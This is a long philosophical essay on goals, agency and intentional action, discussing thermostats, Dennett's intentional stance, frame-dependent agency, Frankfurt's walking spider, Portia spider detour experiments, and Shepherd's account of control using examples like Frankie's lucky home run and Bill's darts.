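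However, a behaviour's function may not be its goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that the movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be its goal. He thought its function was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha doubts the biology and thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the function would still differ from the goal. Selection kept the behaviour because of a benefit that goes along with the right amount of light, while the movement itself tracks the light. We can therefore learn from a history of selection what a behaviour is good for without learning what it aims at.

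Nagel made a different objection to Wright, that natural selection works by chance and no conscious agent does the selecting. Suppes (2012) endorses this in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. The objection is a fair warning against treating evolution as a designer, but an effect can explain why a trait spread even if nobody chose it.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske asked when a goal is the system's own. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a passage in which he compares a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room has cooled to 68°F with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. In each case, an outside event causes an internal state that represents it, and this state causes a response. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause of what the thermostat does. Dretske also asks for the structuring cause, which explains why the internal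 state leads to this response rather than another.

For the thermostat, the structuring cause is an electrician, who knew what the strip's curling indicates and wired it to the furnace for that reason. What the strip indicates matters only because the electrician understood it. A hungry rat, by contrast, presses a bar when it sees one because pressing the bar has brought it food in the past. Learning gave an internal state control over the rat's movements because that state indicates the bar's presence. Dretske thinks a system acts for reasons of its own only when learning has given its internal states control in this way. This condition could in principle also cover a machine whose connections come from training.

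*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to comparing the thermostat with the duke on the grounds that Dutch has one word for "because" that suits the thermostat (*doordat*) and another that suits the duke (*aangezien*). This is weak evidence, since a language can easily have two words for two kinds of causation.

Copied thermostats are a harder case for Dretske's condition. Suppose a thermostat learns over a winter that a certain draught means the room is about to cool, and starts heating early. The factory then copies its circuits into a thousand new thermostats, which behave just as the original does. On Dretske's condition, the original may have a goal of its own, but the copies do not, because they did not learn to start early. He could compare them to perfect forgeries of a banknote, which are worthless because of where they came from. But a banknote's origin matters because of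 how people respond to it, whereas a goal is supposed to explain what the system itself does, and the copies do the same as the original. Dretske can correctly reply that the same behaviour has a different explanation in each case. But then no examination of how a system now regulates itself could show whether its goal is its own.

Daniel Dennett thinks that a thing has a goal if we can predict its behavior well enough by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has one. He calls this taking the intentional stance, and distinguishes it from predicting what a thing will do from its physics or its design. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will switch on the heater because it "believes" the room is at 18°C and "wants" it at 20°C.

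The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought there was something to learn from taking the stance towards a thermostat, but also something wrong with doing so. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* dismisses the same treatment of a vending machine, because it is never true that the machine does what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. Taking the stance towards a thermostat seems wrong partly because it gains us nothing. Anyone who knows about the strip and the contact can predict everything we could predict by attributing beliefs to it, and can also predict what happens with the candle.

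The main difficulty for Dennett is that Martians who could predict people from physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance towards us, and it would be odd if human goals vanished in their presence. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can place an order by phone, by letter or in countless other ways, and only someone who sees these as ways of placing the order can see what they have in common. This is a good answer, but it makes goals depend on a pattern that exists whether or not anybody predicts from it, rather than on the usefulness of a prediction. It also gives a reason to treat the thermostat differently from the broker, since the thermostat has only one way of warming a room.

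### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues extend this worry from goals to agency as a whole. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Drawing largely on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, they list four properties that a system must have to be an agent. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

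Individuality means having a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or of the environment. Likewise, we might count only the strip and contact as the thermostat, or include the heater.

A system is the source of its action only if it exerts some force of its own, so a bird flapping its wings qualifies but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues' 2023 method for finding agents in causal models can give different results depending on which variables the modeller includes.

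Normativity means having a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as having the goal of giving it. Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this problem, which arises when an observer tries to work out from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every course of action then earns the same total, so whatever the system does is optimal. To get a more informative answer, the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

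Adaptivity means that inputs make a difference to outputs. A working thermostat is adaptive if any change of output counts, since it switches on when the room cools, but not if the rule linking temperature to output has to change, since it always responds to a given temperature in the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choice of commitments arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one principle, based on Dennett's stance, could be to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best.

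Abel and colleagues make a good case that agency is relative, but it doesn't follow that it is arbitrary. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and the person measuring doesn't choose either speed. Similarly, once we have drawn a boundary around the thermostat and the heater, we can turn the dial to find out whether the setting controls the heat. This test distinguishes the working thermostat from the broken one, although both may have held the room at 20°C all week. Abel and colleagues note that the problem about rewards arises when we observe without intervening. Their account so far lacks a rule for converting a result in one frame into a result in another, which the physics of moving bodies has.

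The choice of frame also doesn't affect the four properties equally. Choosing a boundary mostly means choosing which thing to ask about, so it is no surprise that the answer can change. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality may seem special in this way, but say that their argument does not rest on it alone. The two verdicts on the thermostat's adaptivity don't really conflict, because one concerns its output, which changes, and the other concerns its rule, which does not. Normativity is the hard case because the frame decides whether there is a goal at all. Even so, some frames are worse than others. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel already suggested that the same system might count as goal-directed from one perspective but not from another. Nagel's example was physics before Newton, in which stones fell and smoke rose in order to reach their natural places. Physicists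 gave up that frame because they found a better explanation, so the choice was not arbitrary.

Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose a frame for its usefulness, but a frame is useful to somebody with a purpose. If whether that person has a purpose also depends on a frame, then somebody has to choose that frame too, and so on. The regress would stop if some systems had goals regardless of how anyone described them. The householder seems to be such a system, since she turned the dial to 20°C because she wanted the room warmer, and it is hard to believe that her wanting this depends on where an observer draws a boundary.

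## The walking spider: guidance by the agent

Unlike a thermostat, a spider has no designer or householder who set its goal, so if it has a goal when it crosses a floor, nobody has a better claim to that goal than the spider. But a spider's body contains many regulators, and much of what they do is not something the spider itself does, as walking is. Its gut, for example, adjusts to its last meal regardless of what the spider is doing. Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) tries to explain this difference. It first argues against causal theories of action, then proposes an account based on guidance.

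### Objections to defining action by its causes

Frankfurt found causal theories of action such as Davidson's implausible because they direct attention away from the event we are asking about and toward what happened before it. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson’s early causal theory*, quotes Frankfurt's complaint that on these theories actions and mere happenings "do not differ essentially in themselves at all". A man who falls on purpose may move exactly like a man who trips, as *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* illustrates with stunts from silent films. The causal theorist distinguishes the two falls by something that happened earlier.

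On its own, this argument is weak. A sunburn can look just like a burn from a lamp, and only its cause makes it a sunburn.

Frankfurt also argues from self-knowledge, in a passage quoted in *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*. If only the past makes a movement an action, then a woman halfway through swimming the Channel can't tell from her present awareness that she is acting. She would have to work it out from how her movements came about, which seems wrong. But a causal theorist can reply that the cause may still be operating. The woman keeps swimming because she still intends to get across, and if she dropped the intention she would climb into the boat, so she can know that she is acting by knowing what she intends.

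Frankfurt's next objection concerns deviant causation. Whatever causes a theorist picks, he says, it is easy to describe a case in which they produce a mere bodily movement rather than an action. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that all such cases lack control.

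Frankfurt says that someone who is acting is "in touch with" the movements of her body in a way that she is not when they occur without her making them. A theory of action based only on earlier causes is compatible with her losing all connection with her body at the moment she begins to act.

Speaks suggests that the causal theorist can meet this by amending the theory to require that the desire and belief go on causing the movement for as long as it lasts. Quite a few defenders of the standard story have said something similar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists examples from 1984 to 2010. So Frankfurt's objections count against a theory on which reasons merely start a movement, but not yet against every causal theory.

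### The driver who does nothing

Frankfurt answers the amended theory with the example of a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Nothing in the driver's mind is causing the car to move, so guidance can't consist in a mental state that keeps causing the movement.

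The philosopher Alfred Mele replies, as Di Nucci reports, that the driver's state of mind is a cause. Without some desire or intention about the car's motion, the driver would have no basis for being satisfied with it. And if he hadn't wanted or decided to coast, he normally would not have coasted. It is natural to conclude that he coasts because he wants to, and to understand "because" causally.

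Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that the driver could have an intention to coast, but needs to show that the driver must have one. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home. Coasting doesn't interfere with that, so he lets it continue. He doesn't intend to stop coasting, but the absence of an intention isn't a state of mind that could cause anything.

Di Nucci adds an argument from Carolina Sartorio about omissions. A bystander fails to jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that this is because he did not form an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If the driver's coasting is likewise an omission, then the absence of an intention explains it.

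It seems right that the driver needs no intention to coast. But Di Nucci concedes something to Mele by allowing that the driver may need the intention to get home in order to intervene. If the driver had no destination and did not care about hitting trees, nothing would prompt him to steer. So a goal of his plays a causal part, even if it keeps him ready to correct the car's movement rather than producing that movement. That is enough for a loose causal theory but not for Davidson's, which requires a desire and a belief that bear on the very thing the driver does.

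Readiness to intervene is also a broad criterion for guidance. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots Jen while an invisible superhero stands by, ready to redirect the bullet if it strays. The shot is accurate and the superhero does nothing. Di Nucci thinks that Ian and the superhero may both have guidance, and that both may have killed Jen intentionally. This is harder to accept for a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, because few people would say that the instructor is also driving when the learner drives well.

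Breathing raises a similar problem. A woman at her desk breathes without thinking about it, but if something blocked the air, she would cough or turn her head. By the standard applied to the coasting driver, she seems to be guiding her breathing all day. Perhaps she is, but then there is no sharp line between what she guides and what merely goes on in her.

### Purposive behaviour and the pupil of the eye

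Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference. The adjustments need not occur, as the coasting car shows. He adds that whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments, so they have to come from an independent mechanism.

This extra condition helps with the marble in the bowl. The push that sends the marble up the side also explains why it rolls back, because it gave the marble the height from which it falls, so the marble arguably fails the condition. The thermostat passes, because a cold night explains why a room cools but not why the heater comes on, which takes a strip and a switch. Bedau's pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet is a harder case, since the push that displaces the bob does not explain the magnet's pull. Frankfurt can tolerate an occasional wrong result more easily than Rosenblueth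 and his colleagues could, because he does not think purposive behaviour is already action.

His example is the widening of a person's pupils when the light fades. Mechanisms in her body guide this movement, and it is purposive. But she does not widen her pupils herself, because she cannot be identified with the mechanism that guides them. If she reaches for a lamp, she guides the movement herself.

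Speaks sets out the resulting scheme as a series of levels.

| Frankfurt's term | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purposive behaviour | Some mechanism stands ready to compensate for interference | Pupils widening, a spider's digestion |
| Intentional movement | The guidance is the agent's own | A spider walking, a person fiddling with a candy wrapper |
| Intentional action | The agent also intends the movement, more or less deliberately and self-consciously | Phoning a friend |

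"Intentional movement" is an unfortunate name, since such movement doesn't require an intention. Frankfurt also separates guidance from freedom. A person can guide a movement she can't stop herself from making, and she is still acting. A spider therefore doesn't need to be able to choose otherwise to act.

### The boy with the strings

Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move similarly because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The first spider moves its legs, while the second spider's leg movements merely happen to it. Frankfurt thinks the same contrast holds between a person raising her arm and her arm going up.

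*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* turns this into an explicit argument. Spiders both act and have things happen to them, and the contrast is the same in people. But spiders don't have intentions or deliberate. So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders and, if the contrast really is the same, it can't explain it in people either. Frankfurt concludes that an account of action must not depend on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders and their ilk". People can do things that spiders can't, such as act on a considered plan, but that belongs to the bottom row of the table.

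Frankfurt starts with what people and spiders share, so he avoids the difficulty that Pacherie finds in taking human intentional action as the model, but he risks misdescribing spiders.

The lecturer at first told students that no amount of research would convincingly show that spiders have intentions. A first-year student objected that they might, so the lecturer checked. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* reports the findings, which come mostly from Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's 2011 review of research on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders.

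### Detours and prey choice

In one set of experiments, a *Portia fimbriata* starts on top of a central pole. From there it can see a lure, a dead spider mounted in a lifelike posture on a cork disc. The experimenters place the lure at random on either the left or the right of two ramps. The lure is too far away for *Portia* to leap to it, so the spider has to climb down to the floor, where it can no longer see the lure, walk to one of two other poles, and climb that pole to reach the ramp.

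In some versions, *Portia* had to walk past the wrong pole to get to the correct one, and in others it had to first head directly away from the prey. It had never taken or seen these paths before. According to Jackson and Cross, it still chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

A spider that guessed would choose the correct pole half the time. If 20 spiders each guessed once, 15 or more would choose correctly only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would be good evidence against guessing even if a quarter of the spiders chose the wrong pole. A pursuer that moved closer to the prey at every step would do badly when the route begins by leading away. So *Portia* is doing something that the torpedo can't do, and it keeps doing it after the target has disappeared from view.

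In the Philippines, *Portia labiata* hunts a spitting spider, *Scytodes pallida*. Approaching head-on would expose *Portia* to the spit, so it takes a detour and comes up from behind. However, *Scytodes* females carry their eggs in their mouths and are reluctant to release them, which they must do before they can spit. Li and Jackson found in 2003 that *Portia labiata* skips the detour when the female is carrying eggs and takes the shorter route from the front.

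*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* rightly denies that this shrewd-looking behaviour is evidence of planning. Natural selection could have given these spiders a fixed response to a familiar enemy, such as approaching directly whenever the enemy has eggs in its mouth. The detour experiments are better evidence because the layout was new to the spiders.

Whether *Portia* has intentions depends on what an intention is. If intentions are parts of plans of the kind Bratman describes, which settle conflicts between a person's projects and hold over time, the experiments fall far short of showing that the spider has them. If an intention is just a representation of an outcome that guides behaviour towards it, the detours are fairly good evidence. But there may be a simpler explanation. From the top of the pole, the spider could visually trace whatever connects to the lure back to the floor, and then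 head for that spot. It would still have to retain something about where to go while it could not see the prey.

The lecture raises a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, one of his premises is false. If they don't, some other kind of representation must guide their walking. In that case, human and spider action depend on different kinds of state, which undermines the claim that the contrast is the same in both.

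The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock keep time by different means, yet the contrast between a working clock and a stopped one is the same for both. Likewise, people and spiders could guide their movements by different means. However, a causal theorist can accept this and say that people and spiders both have a state that represents a goal and helps bring it about. Frankfurt's argument would then show that an action needn't involve a full human intention, but not that it can occur without any guiding representation.

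### What makes guidance the agent's own

More importantly, Frankfurt doesn't say what makes a mechanism's regulation the agent's own. He says that a person can't be identified with the mechanism that widens her pupils, but he gives no test for when she can be identified with a mechanism. Her ignorance of how it works can't be the test, because the muscles she uses to reach for a lamp also depend on mechanisms she knows nothing about. Shepherd later required the guiding plan to be a state of the agent. Cases of anarchic hand, in which a patient's hand grasps things the patient does not mean to take, show why some such requirement is needed.

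In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the American philosopher Tyler Burge takes primitive agency to be coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that serves a function for it and comes from its central capacities for behaviour, not just from a subsystem. Some single-celled organisms qualify. A paramecium, which lives in ponds, swims by beating the many tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way, and Burge counts this as agency. It also has small chambers that pump out surplus water, but this pumping does not qualify because only part of the organism is at work. Burge does not attribute perception or any representation of a goal to the paramecium, and he thinks agency evolved before either.

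Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, begins instead from psychological research on primates. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. A bright object that suddenly appears at the edge of its view captures its attention, and the macaque does not guide that shift. Psychologists attribute this shift to a system that responds quickly to anything physically conspicuous and is very hard to suppress. A different system takes account of goals and expectations. Both systems assign priorities to locations on a kind of map of the scene, and attention goes to the location with the highest priority.

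Buehler argues that the macaque guides a shift of attention when its central executive system controls the shift. This system coordinates information from the senses and other parts of the mind, and allocates limited memory and processing among them. It can switch between tasks, keep relevant information active, and inhibit distractions or habitual responses. A macaque that keeps looking for berries while ignoring a rustling leaf is using the last two abilities.

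This answer is much more specific than Frankfurt's, and it correctly excludes the widening of the pupil, which doesn't need executive control. It also distinguishes a person's picking up an apple from the many calculations about finger angles that her motor system makes on the way. But Buehler doesn't claim that every agent must meet this condition. For animals other than primates, he conjectures that an individual guides a process when the individual's central structures control it. These structures integrate the activity of the individual's subsystems and need not be psychological. A paramecium might therefore qualify, if something in the cell coordinates its activities in the right way.

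Research on spiders gives some reason to doubt this conjecture. Scientific American's *Spider Legs Build Webs without the Brain's Help* describes work that Fritz Vollrath and Thiemo Krink published in 2020. According to this research, each leg of a web-building spider works as a semi-independent "computer", with sensors that detect the leg's immediate surroundings and trigger its movements. Even a spider with four shortened legs on one side could spin a perfect web. If walking works in a similar way, many of the adjustments Frankfurt had in mind take place in a leg, and it isn't obvious that the spider itself makes them.

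For Burge, it may be enough that the legs work together in something the whole spider does. Buehler would have to find the spider's guidance in whatever sets the direction and coordinates the legs. No leg could have picked the correct pole in the detour experiments. The spider saw the lure from one place, and this affected where all its legs took it later, when the lure was out of sight. So the experiments give stronger support to the claim that the whole spider guides its walk than to the claim that it has intentions.

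Neither answer is complete, as shivering shows. When a person gets cold, her brain makes muscles all over her body shake, which warms her up. The response is coordinated, useful and centrally controlled, but she doesn't guide it. Burge can say that shivering does not come from her capacities for behaviour, but he then has to identify those capacities without assuming that behaviour is what an agent does. Buehler can say that her executive system doesn't control it. Shivering is harder for his wider conjecture to handle, because the part of the brain that controls body temperature also integrates the activity of several subsystems.

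Shivering continues whatever else a person is doing, even trying to thread a needle. But a spider can stop walking to meet its other needs, as when it freezes because a predator has appeared. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, suggests that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. This seems a promising way to explain why walking belongs to the spider and shivering does not belong to the person. However, it makes ownership a matter of degree, while Frankfurt's contrast between the spider and the strings looks sharp.

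### Does the spider have to feel anything?

Frankfurt's definition of guidance doesn't mention feeling, though his remark about being in touch with one's movements might suggest that guidance involves experience. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* asks whether spiders are in touch with their movements in this way too. If being in touch means feeling oneself move, Frankfurt must either credit spiders with feelings or give up the claim that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. But his definition requires only that the agent be ready and able to correct its movements, which it can be as long as information about its limbs reaches whatever would correct them.

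Feeling a movement doesn't make it one's own action. A person can feel herself shiver, but shivering is not her action. The person with the candy wrapper seems to act without noticing that her fingers are moving. So experience does not seem to be what separates walking from digestion.

An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's leg movements as having a purpose "for the spider". This can mean just that walking serves the spider's needs, or a goal that the spider represents, whether or not walking feels like anything. The phrase therefore doesn't imply that an agent must have experience, although someone could still argue that it does, on the grounds that nothing can be for a creature that has no point of view.

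Research on what jumping spiders perceive does not settle whether they have experiences. In 2021 Massimo De Agrò and colleagues showed moving dots to 60 jumping spiders of the species *Menemerus semilimbatus*, as ScienceAlert reports. People can recognise a walking human from 11 dots placed at the main joints, and the team made similar displays based on a spider's joints, along with others that moved like no living creature. Neuroscience News' *A New Spidey Sense* describes how they held each spider still above a ball floating on compressed air, so that its legs turned the ball according to where it was trying to go. The spiders told the displays apart and turned more often towards the less lifelike movement, perhaps to get a better look at it. But a system could sort patterns of movement and turn towards the less lifelike one without experiencing either.

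Frankfurt's verdict therefore doesn't depend on whether spiders have experience, but for the same reason it is hard to confine to animals. Suppose an engineer builds an eight-legged machine that finds its way round obstacles and recovers its balance when someone shoves it. If a boy tied strings to its legs and pulled them, the legs would move, but the machine wouldn't be moving them. If the machine had a fan to cool its battery, the cooling would be done by a part rather than by the whole machine. So Frankfurt's two contrasts for the spider, with the strings and with digestion, also apply to the machine. Anyone who thinks that the spider guides its movements but the machine doesn't has to point to some further difference. Barandiaran and his colleagues would point to metabolism, and others to experience, but Frankfurt's account of guidance includes neither.

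## The lucky home run: control, intentional action and skill

Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car because he is prepared to correct its course, but Frankfurt does not say how good he has to be at correcting it. A driver who would steer into the ditch nine times out of ten is also prepared to intervene. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) builds a theory around this question, and one of its main examples is a man who does exactly what he intended despite having almost no ability to do it.

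Frankie is a baseball player who has never hit a home run. When he practices with a ball on a tee, he hits the tee more often than the ball. But a film has just convinced him that he only needs to believe in himself, so he shuts his eyes and swings, intending to swing hard and hit a home run. The ball lands just beyond the fence.

In an example from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets the philosopher so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over.

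Both men got the result they intended, and in both cases the intention helped to cause it. On the crudest causal theory, Frankie intentionally hit the home run and the philosopher intentionally knocked over the glass, which seems wrong. Shepherd allows that Frankie had some control over his swing, though not over where the ball went. The philosopher did not even control his hand. His case, like that of Davidson's climber, is one of deviant causation, in which the causal chain goes wrong between the intention and the movement. The chain can also go wrong between the movement and the result. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise startles a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

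One could add that the intention must cause the result in a controlled way. But if control just means that the intention causes the result in the right way, the explanation is circular. Shepherd tries to avoid this by first explaining what it is to have control, whether or not the agent is using it.

### Plans and plan-states

On this theory, control is always relative to a plan-state, which must meet three requirements. It must represent something as to be done. It must help bring that thing about, partly because its content specifies a way to do it, so that the agent's progress is not accidental. And it must be a state of the agent, like an intention or a fear, rather than of some part of the agent, such as the early visual system. Intentions are the clearest examples, but Shepherd allows that desires, urges and perhaps even pains could also qualify.

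He takes his model of a plan from the philosopher Myles Brand. A plan consists of types of behaviour, an ordering of them, and a specification of which results are the goals. A plan for shaving includes putting on cream before passing a razor over the skin. Two people can follow the same recipe with different plans. If one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe, only the first fails when the cake comes out badly.

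A plan can have a single step, such as "move left", and it could take the form of a map or a mental image instead of a sentence. But a goal alone is not a plan. The contact in a thermostat fixes a temperature without setting out any way of reaching it, so it probably isn't a plan-state even if we ignore the question of whether a thermostat is an agent. (Someone could reply that the wiring adds a one-step plan, to switch on the heater.)

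Behaviour can match a plan more or less closely. Becky intends to shoot a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. The ball hits the front of the rim, then the backboard, and drops in. She has exercised quite a lot of control, though less than if the ball had gone in as she planned, and more than if it had bounced out. But a close match is not enough for control, because Frankie's lucky home run matched his plan perfectly.

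### Eleven bullseyes in a hundred

Frankie could not repeat the home run. Shepherd asks what would happen if the pitch came in a mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or if Frankie's muscles were slightly more tired. Someone has control to the extent that she can keep matching her behaviour to her plan despite variations like these, an ability he calls flexible repeatability.

An agent's degree of control is her success rate across a chosen set of circumstances. In each of them, she has the same plan-state and it helps to cause her behaviour. We decide how closely her behaviour must match the plan-state to count as a success, then divide the number of successes by the number of circumstances.

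Suppose Bill intends to hit the bullseye with a dart in each of 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his control at that standard is 0.11. He gets within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control at those looser standards is 0.46 and 0.82. Describing his control takes more than one of these figures, because 0.11 alone would make him look hopeless and 0.82 alone wouldn't show how rarely he hits the bullseye.

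The figures also depend on the circumstances. The totals in this table are Shepherd's, but the split between two places was added for illustration. Bill makes half his throws at his usual pub and half in a noisy hall with borrowed darts.

| Standard of success | All 100 throws | 50 at the pub | 50 in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye | 11 (0.11) | 9 (0.18) | 2 (0.04) |
| Within one inch | 46 (0.46) | 30 (0.60) | 16 (0.32) |
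| Within five inches | 82 (0.82) | 45 (0.90) | 37 (0.74) |

At the strictest standard, Bill has more than four times as much control in the pub as in the hall. The overall figure of 0.11 matches his control in neither place, and it depends on how many darts he throws in each. At the same rates, it would rise to about 0.17 if he threw 90 darts in the pub and 10 in the hall, and fall to about 0.05 if he threw 10 in the pub and 90 in the hall.

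Shepherd therefore neither treats one set of circumstances as basic nor merges all the sets into one. He imagines someone whose control is 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. An average would hide whatever makes the last figure so low, perhaps fatigue, anxiety or an obstacle. He prefers a profile of the separate results, something like a multidimensional histogram. With such profiles, we can't always say which of two people has more control, because an amateur might beat a professional in the amateur's own pub but lose everywhere else.

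Their plans may differ too. A professional aiming at the triple twenty may have a plan that covers his stance, grip and where he directs his attention, while the amateur just throws. To compare the two players, Shepherd also defines control with respect to a goal that both plans include.

The difference between having control and exercising it helps with a problem that Frankfurt left open. The driving instructor with a second brake pedal has a good deal of control over the car, but she isn't exercising it while the learner drives well, so we need not say that she is driving. The coasting driver is probably in the same position. Shepherd thinks that people who intentionally leave something undone need to have control over the relevant events but need not exercise it.

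### Causing a result in the right way

Whether a particular success looks like a fluke depends on the set of circumstances we judge it against. Tormund, for example, is anxious but well rested. He usually does badly in circumstances that hold his anxiety fixed and well in circumstances that hold his rest fixed, so if he succeeds now, his success looks abnormal against the first set and normal against the second. Shepherd's solution is to start from the actual occasion, include everything relevant about it, and then ask how an occasion of that type could have gone differently. He calls the result a comprehensive set of circumstances.

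For Shepherd, an agent's plan-state causes her behaviour non-deviantly if the behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is normal for her across the comprehensive set, and if it comes about by causal pathways that lead to that degree of match often enough when she takes them. She exercises control when she matches her behaviour to her plan in this way. Frankie's home run meets neither condition, because it is far outside his normal range and his blind swings hardly ever lead to one. A trembling hand could have gone anywhere, including away from the glass. The definition is not circular, because it does not mention control or "the right way".

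But Shepherd may give reliability too much weight. Suppose the philosopher is so nervous that forming the intention always makes his hand shake, and that he always rests his hand beside the glass. The tremor then reliably knocks the glass over. If he planned to reach out and push it, Shepherd can answer that trembling was not the means he planned. But if he planned only to knock the glass over somehow, the tremor seems to count as an exercise of control on Shepherd's account.

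Shepherd accepts a similar result for an angel balanced on the head of a pin. Its intentions produce random movements, but any movement will make it fall, so whenever it intends to fall, it does. He counts this as non-deviant and remarks that success is sometimes easy. That verdict is acceptable for the angel, which has no trouble carrying out a very simple plan, but harder to accept for the philosopher, whose hand shakes because he is upset. However often this happened, many people would still deny that he knocked the glass over intentionally.

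### Good plans, dice and base hits

Shepherd defines intentional action as the exercise of enough control in carrying out a good plan. A plan is good if following it is a reliable way of doing what the person intends to do. Suppose LeBron plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles, tells his driver the right airport, finds the right plane and arrives. He has gotten there intentionally. If he had boarded the wrong plane and strong winds had blown it to Los Angeles, he would have arrived unintentionally, because he would not have followed his plan. To be intentional, a result must also be part of the plan. A sniper who is only trying to kill a soldier does not intentionally alert the enemy, even if he knows his shot will alert them.

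How much control an intentional action requires is left vague, though it can be surprisingly little. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) discuss the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, against a league average of .263, and so failed to get a hit in almost two out of three official attempts. They think he still got many of his hits intentionally, because his higher rate came from control and not from luck. They hesitate to say the same of a hole-in-one by the greatest golfer of all time, since even a professional's chance of one is about 1 in 3,000.

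Shepherd and Carter use Pujols to improve on Davidson's example of the man making carbon copies. Critics replied that the man's success is too lucky to be intentional, and one compared it to buying a lottery ticket. That objection is much less plausible for Pujols. But if he fails so often, he usually doesn't know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, even if he believes it and turns out to be right. So a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it, because knowledge requires more reliable success in similar circumstances than intentional action does. A critic could say that Pujols intentionally swings and only hopes for the hit, but then people would hardly ever do anything difficult intentionally.

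Mele and Moser argue that a high chance of success is not always a sign of control. In an example they credit to Michael Costa, Mike will win $20 if he rolls anything except a double six, and he rolls a seven. His chance of winning is 35 in 36, or about 97% (Shepherd puts it at 92%). They deny that he wins intentionally, because he has no control over which sides land face up.

Shepherd disagrees, and compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Sometimes Nash knows why he missed, but at other times he has done everything he can and the ball still doesn't go in. After a certain point, neither he nor Mike can intervene. If Nash acts intentionally when he scores, Shepherd sees no good reason to deny that Mike does when he wins.

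He admits that this is unintuitive, and the two cases do differ. Nash could easily miss if he wanted to, whereas Mike, if he wanted a double six, would throw the dice in much the same way and almost certainly fail. The philosopher John Bishop makes this sort of difference essential to control. On his account, an agent has control only if her behaviour would have changed to match had she intended something else, across a wide enough range of alternatives.

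Shepherd replies that someone can exercise control in carrying out one plan even if she would fail at every variation on it. An example from Erasmus Mayr also raises a problem for Bishop's condition. A man who can wiggle his ears in only one way would produce the same wiggle whether he intended a fast one or a slow one, but he still seems to wiggle them intentionally. Perhaps ordinary talk of control doesn't distinguish how reliably a person succeeds from how much the result would change with her aims.

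### Who selects the circumstances?

Each of these verdicts depends on which set of circumstances we choose. If we hold everything fixed, including the path of the ball and the arc of the bat, Frankie hits a home run every time. If the set contains only his home run and one miss, his success rate is 0.5.

Shepherd has principles for excluding such sets. A well-selected set must be large enough that adding members makes no real difference to the result, and it should specify which factors vary and which do not. The exact repetitions of Frankie's swing can pass the size test, because adding more of them changes nothing. They are counted against by the more general principle that selecting a set should resemble building an accurate causal model of the agent in her surroundings. But Shepherd also says that the choice depends to some extent on the selector's theoretical interests.

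This is a minor problem for measuring control, since Bill's 0.18 in the pub and 0.04 in the hall are both correct. It matters more for intentional action, where we want to know whether a person did something intentionally on a single occasion.

Robin shoots an arrow that has to curve round a bend to reach its target. Out of his sight, a swirling wind pushes it off course, but its tail then grazes a tree, which puts it back. Ernest Sosa says that in such cases the archer does not hit the target intentionally, because the success does not manifest his competence. Sosa treats "manifesting" as a basic notion that we grasp by intuition.

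For Shepherd, Robin hits the target intentionally if the wind and the tree always work this way at the bend, because they are then simply part of how arrows get to the target. If the wind could easily have swirled differently, Robin was lucky.

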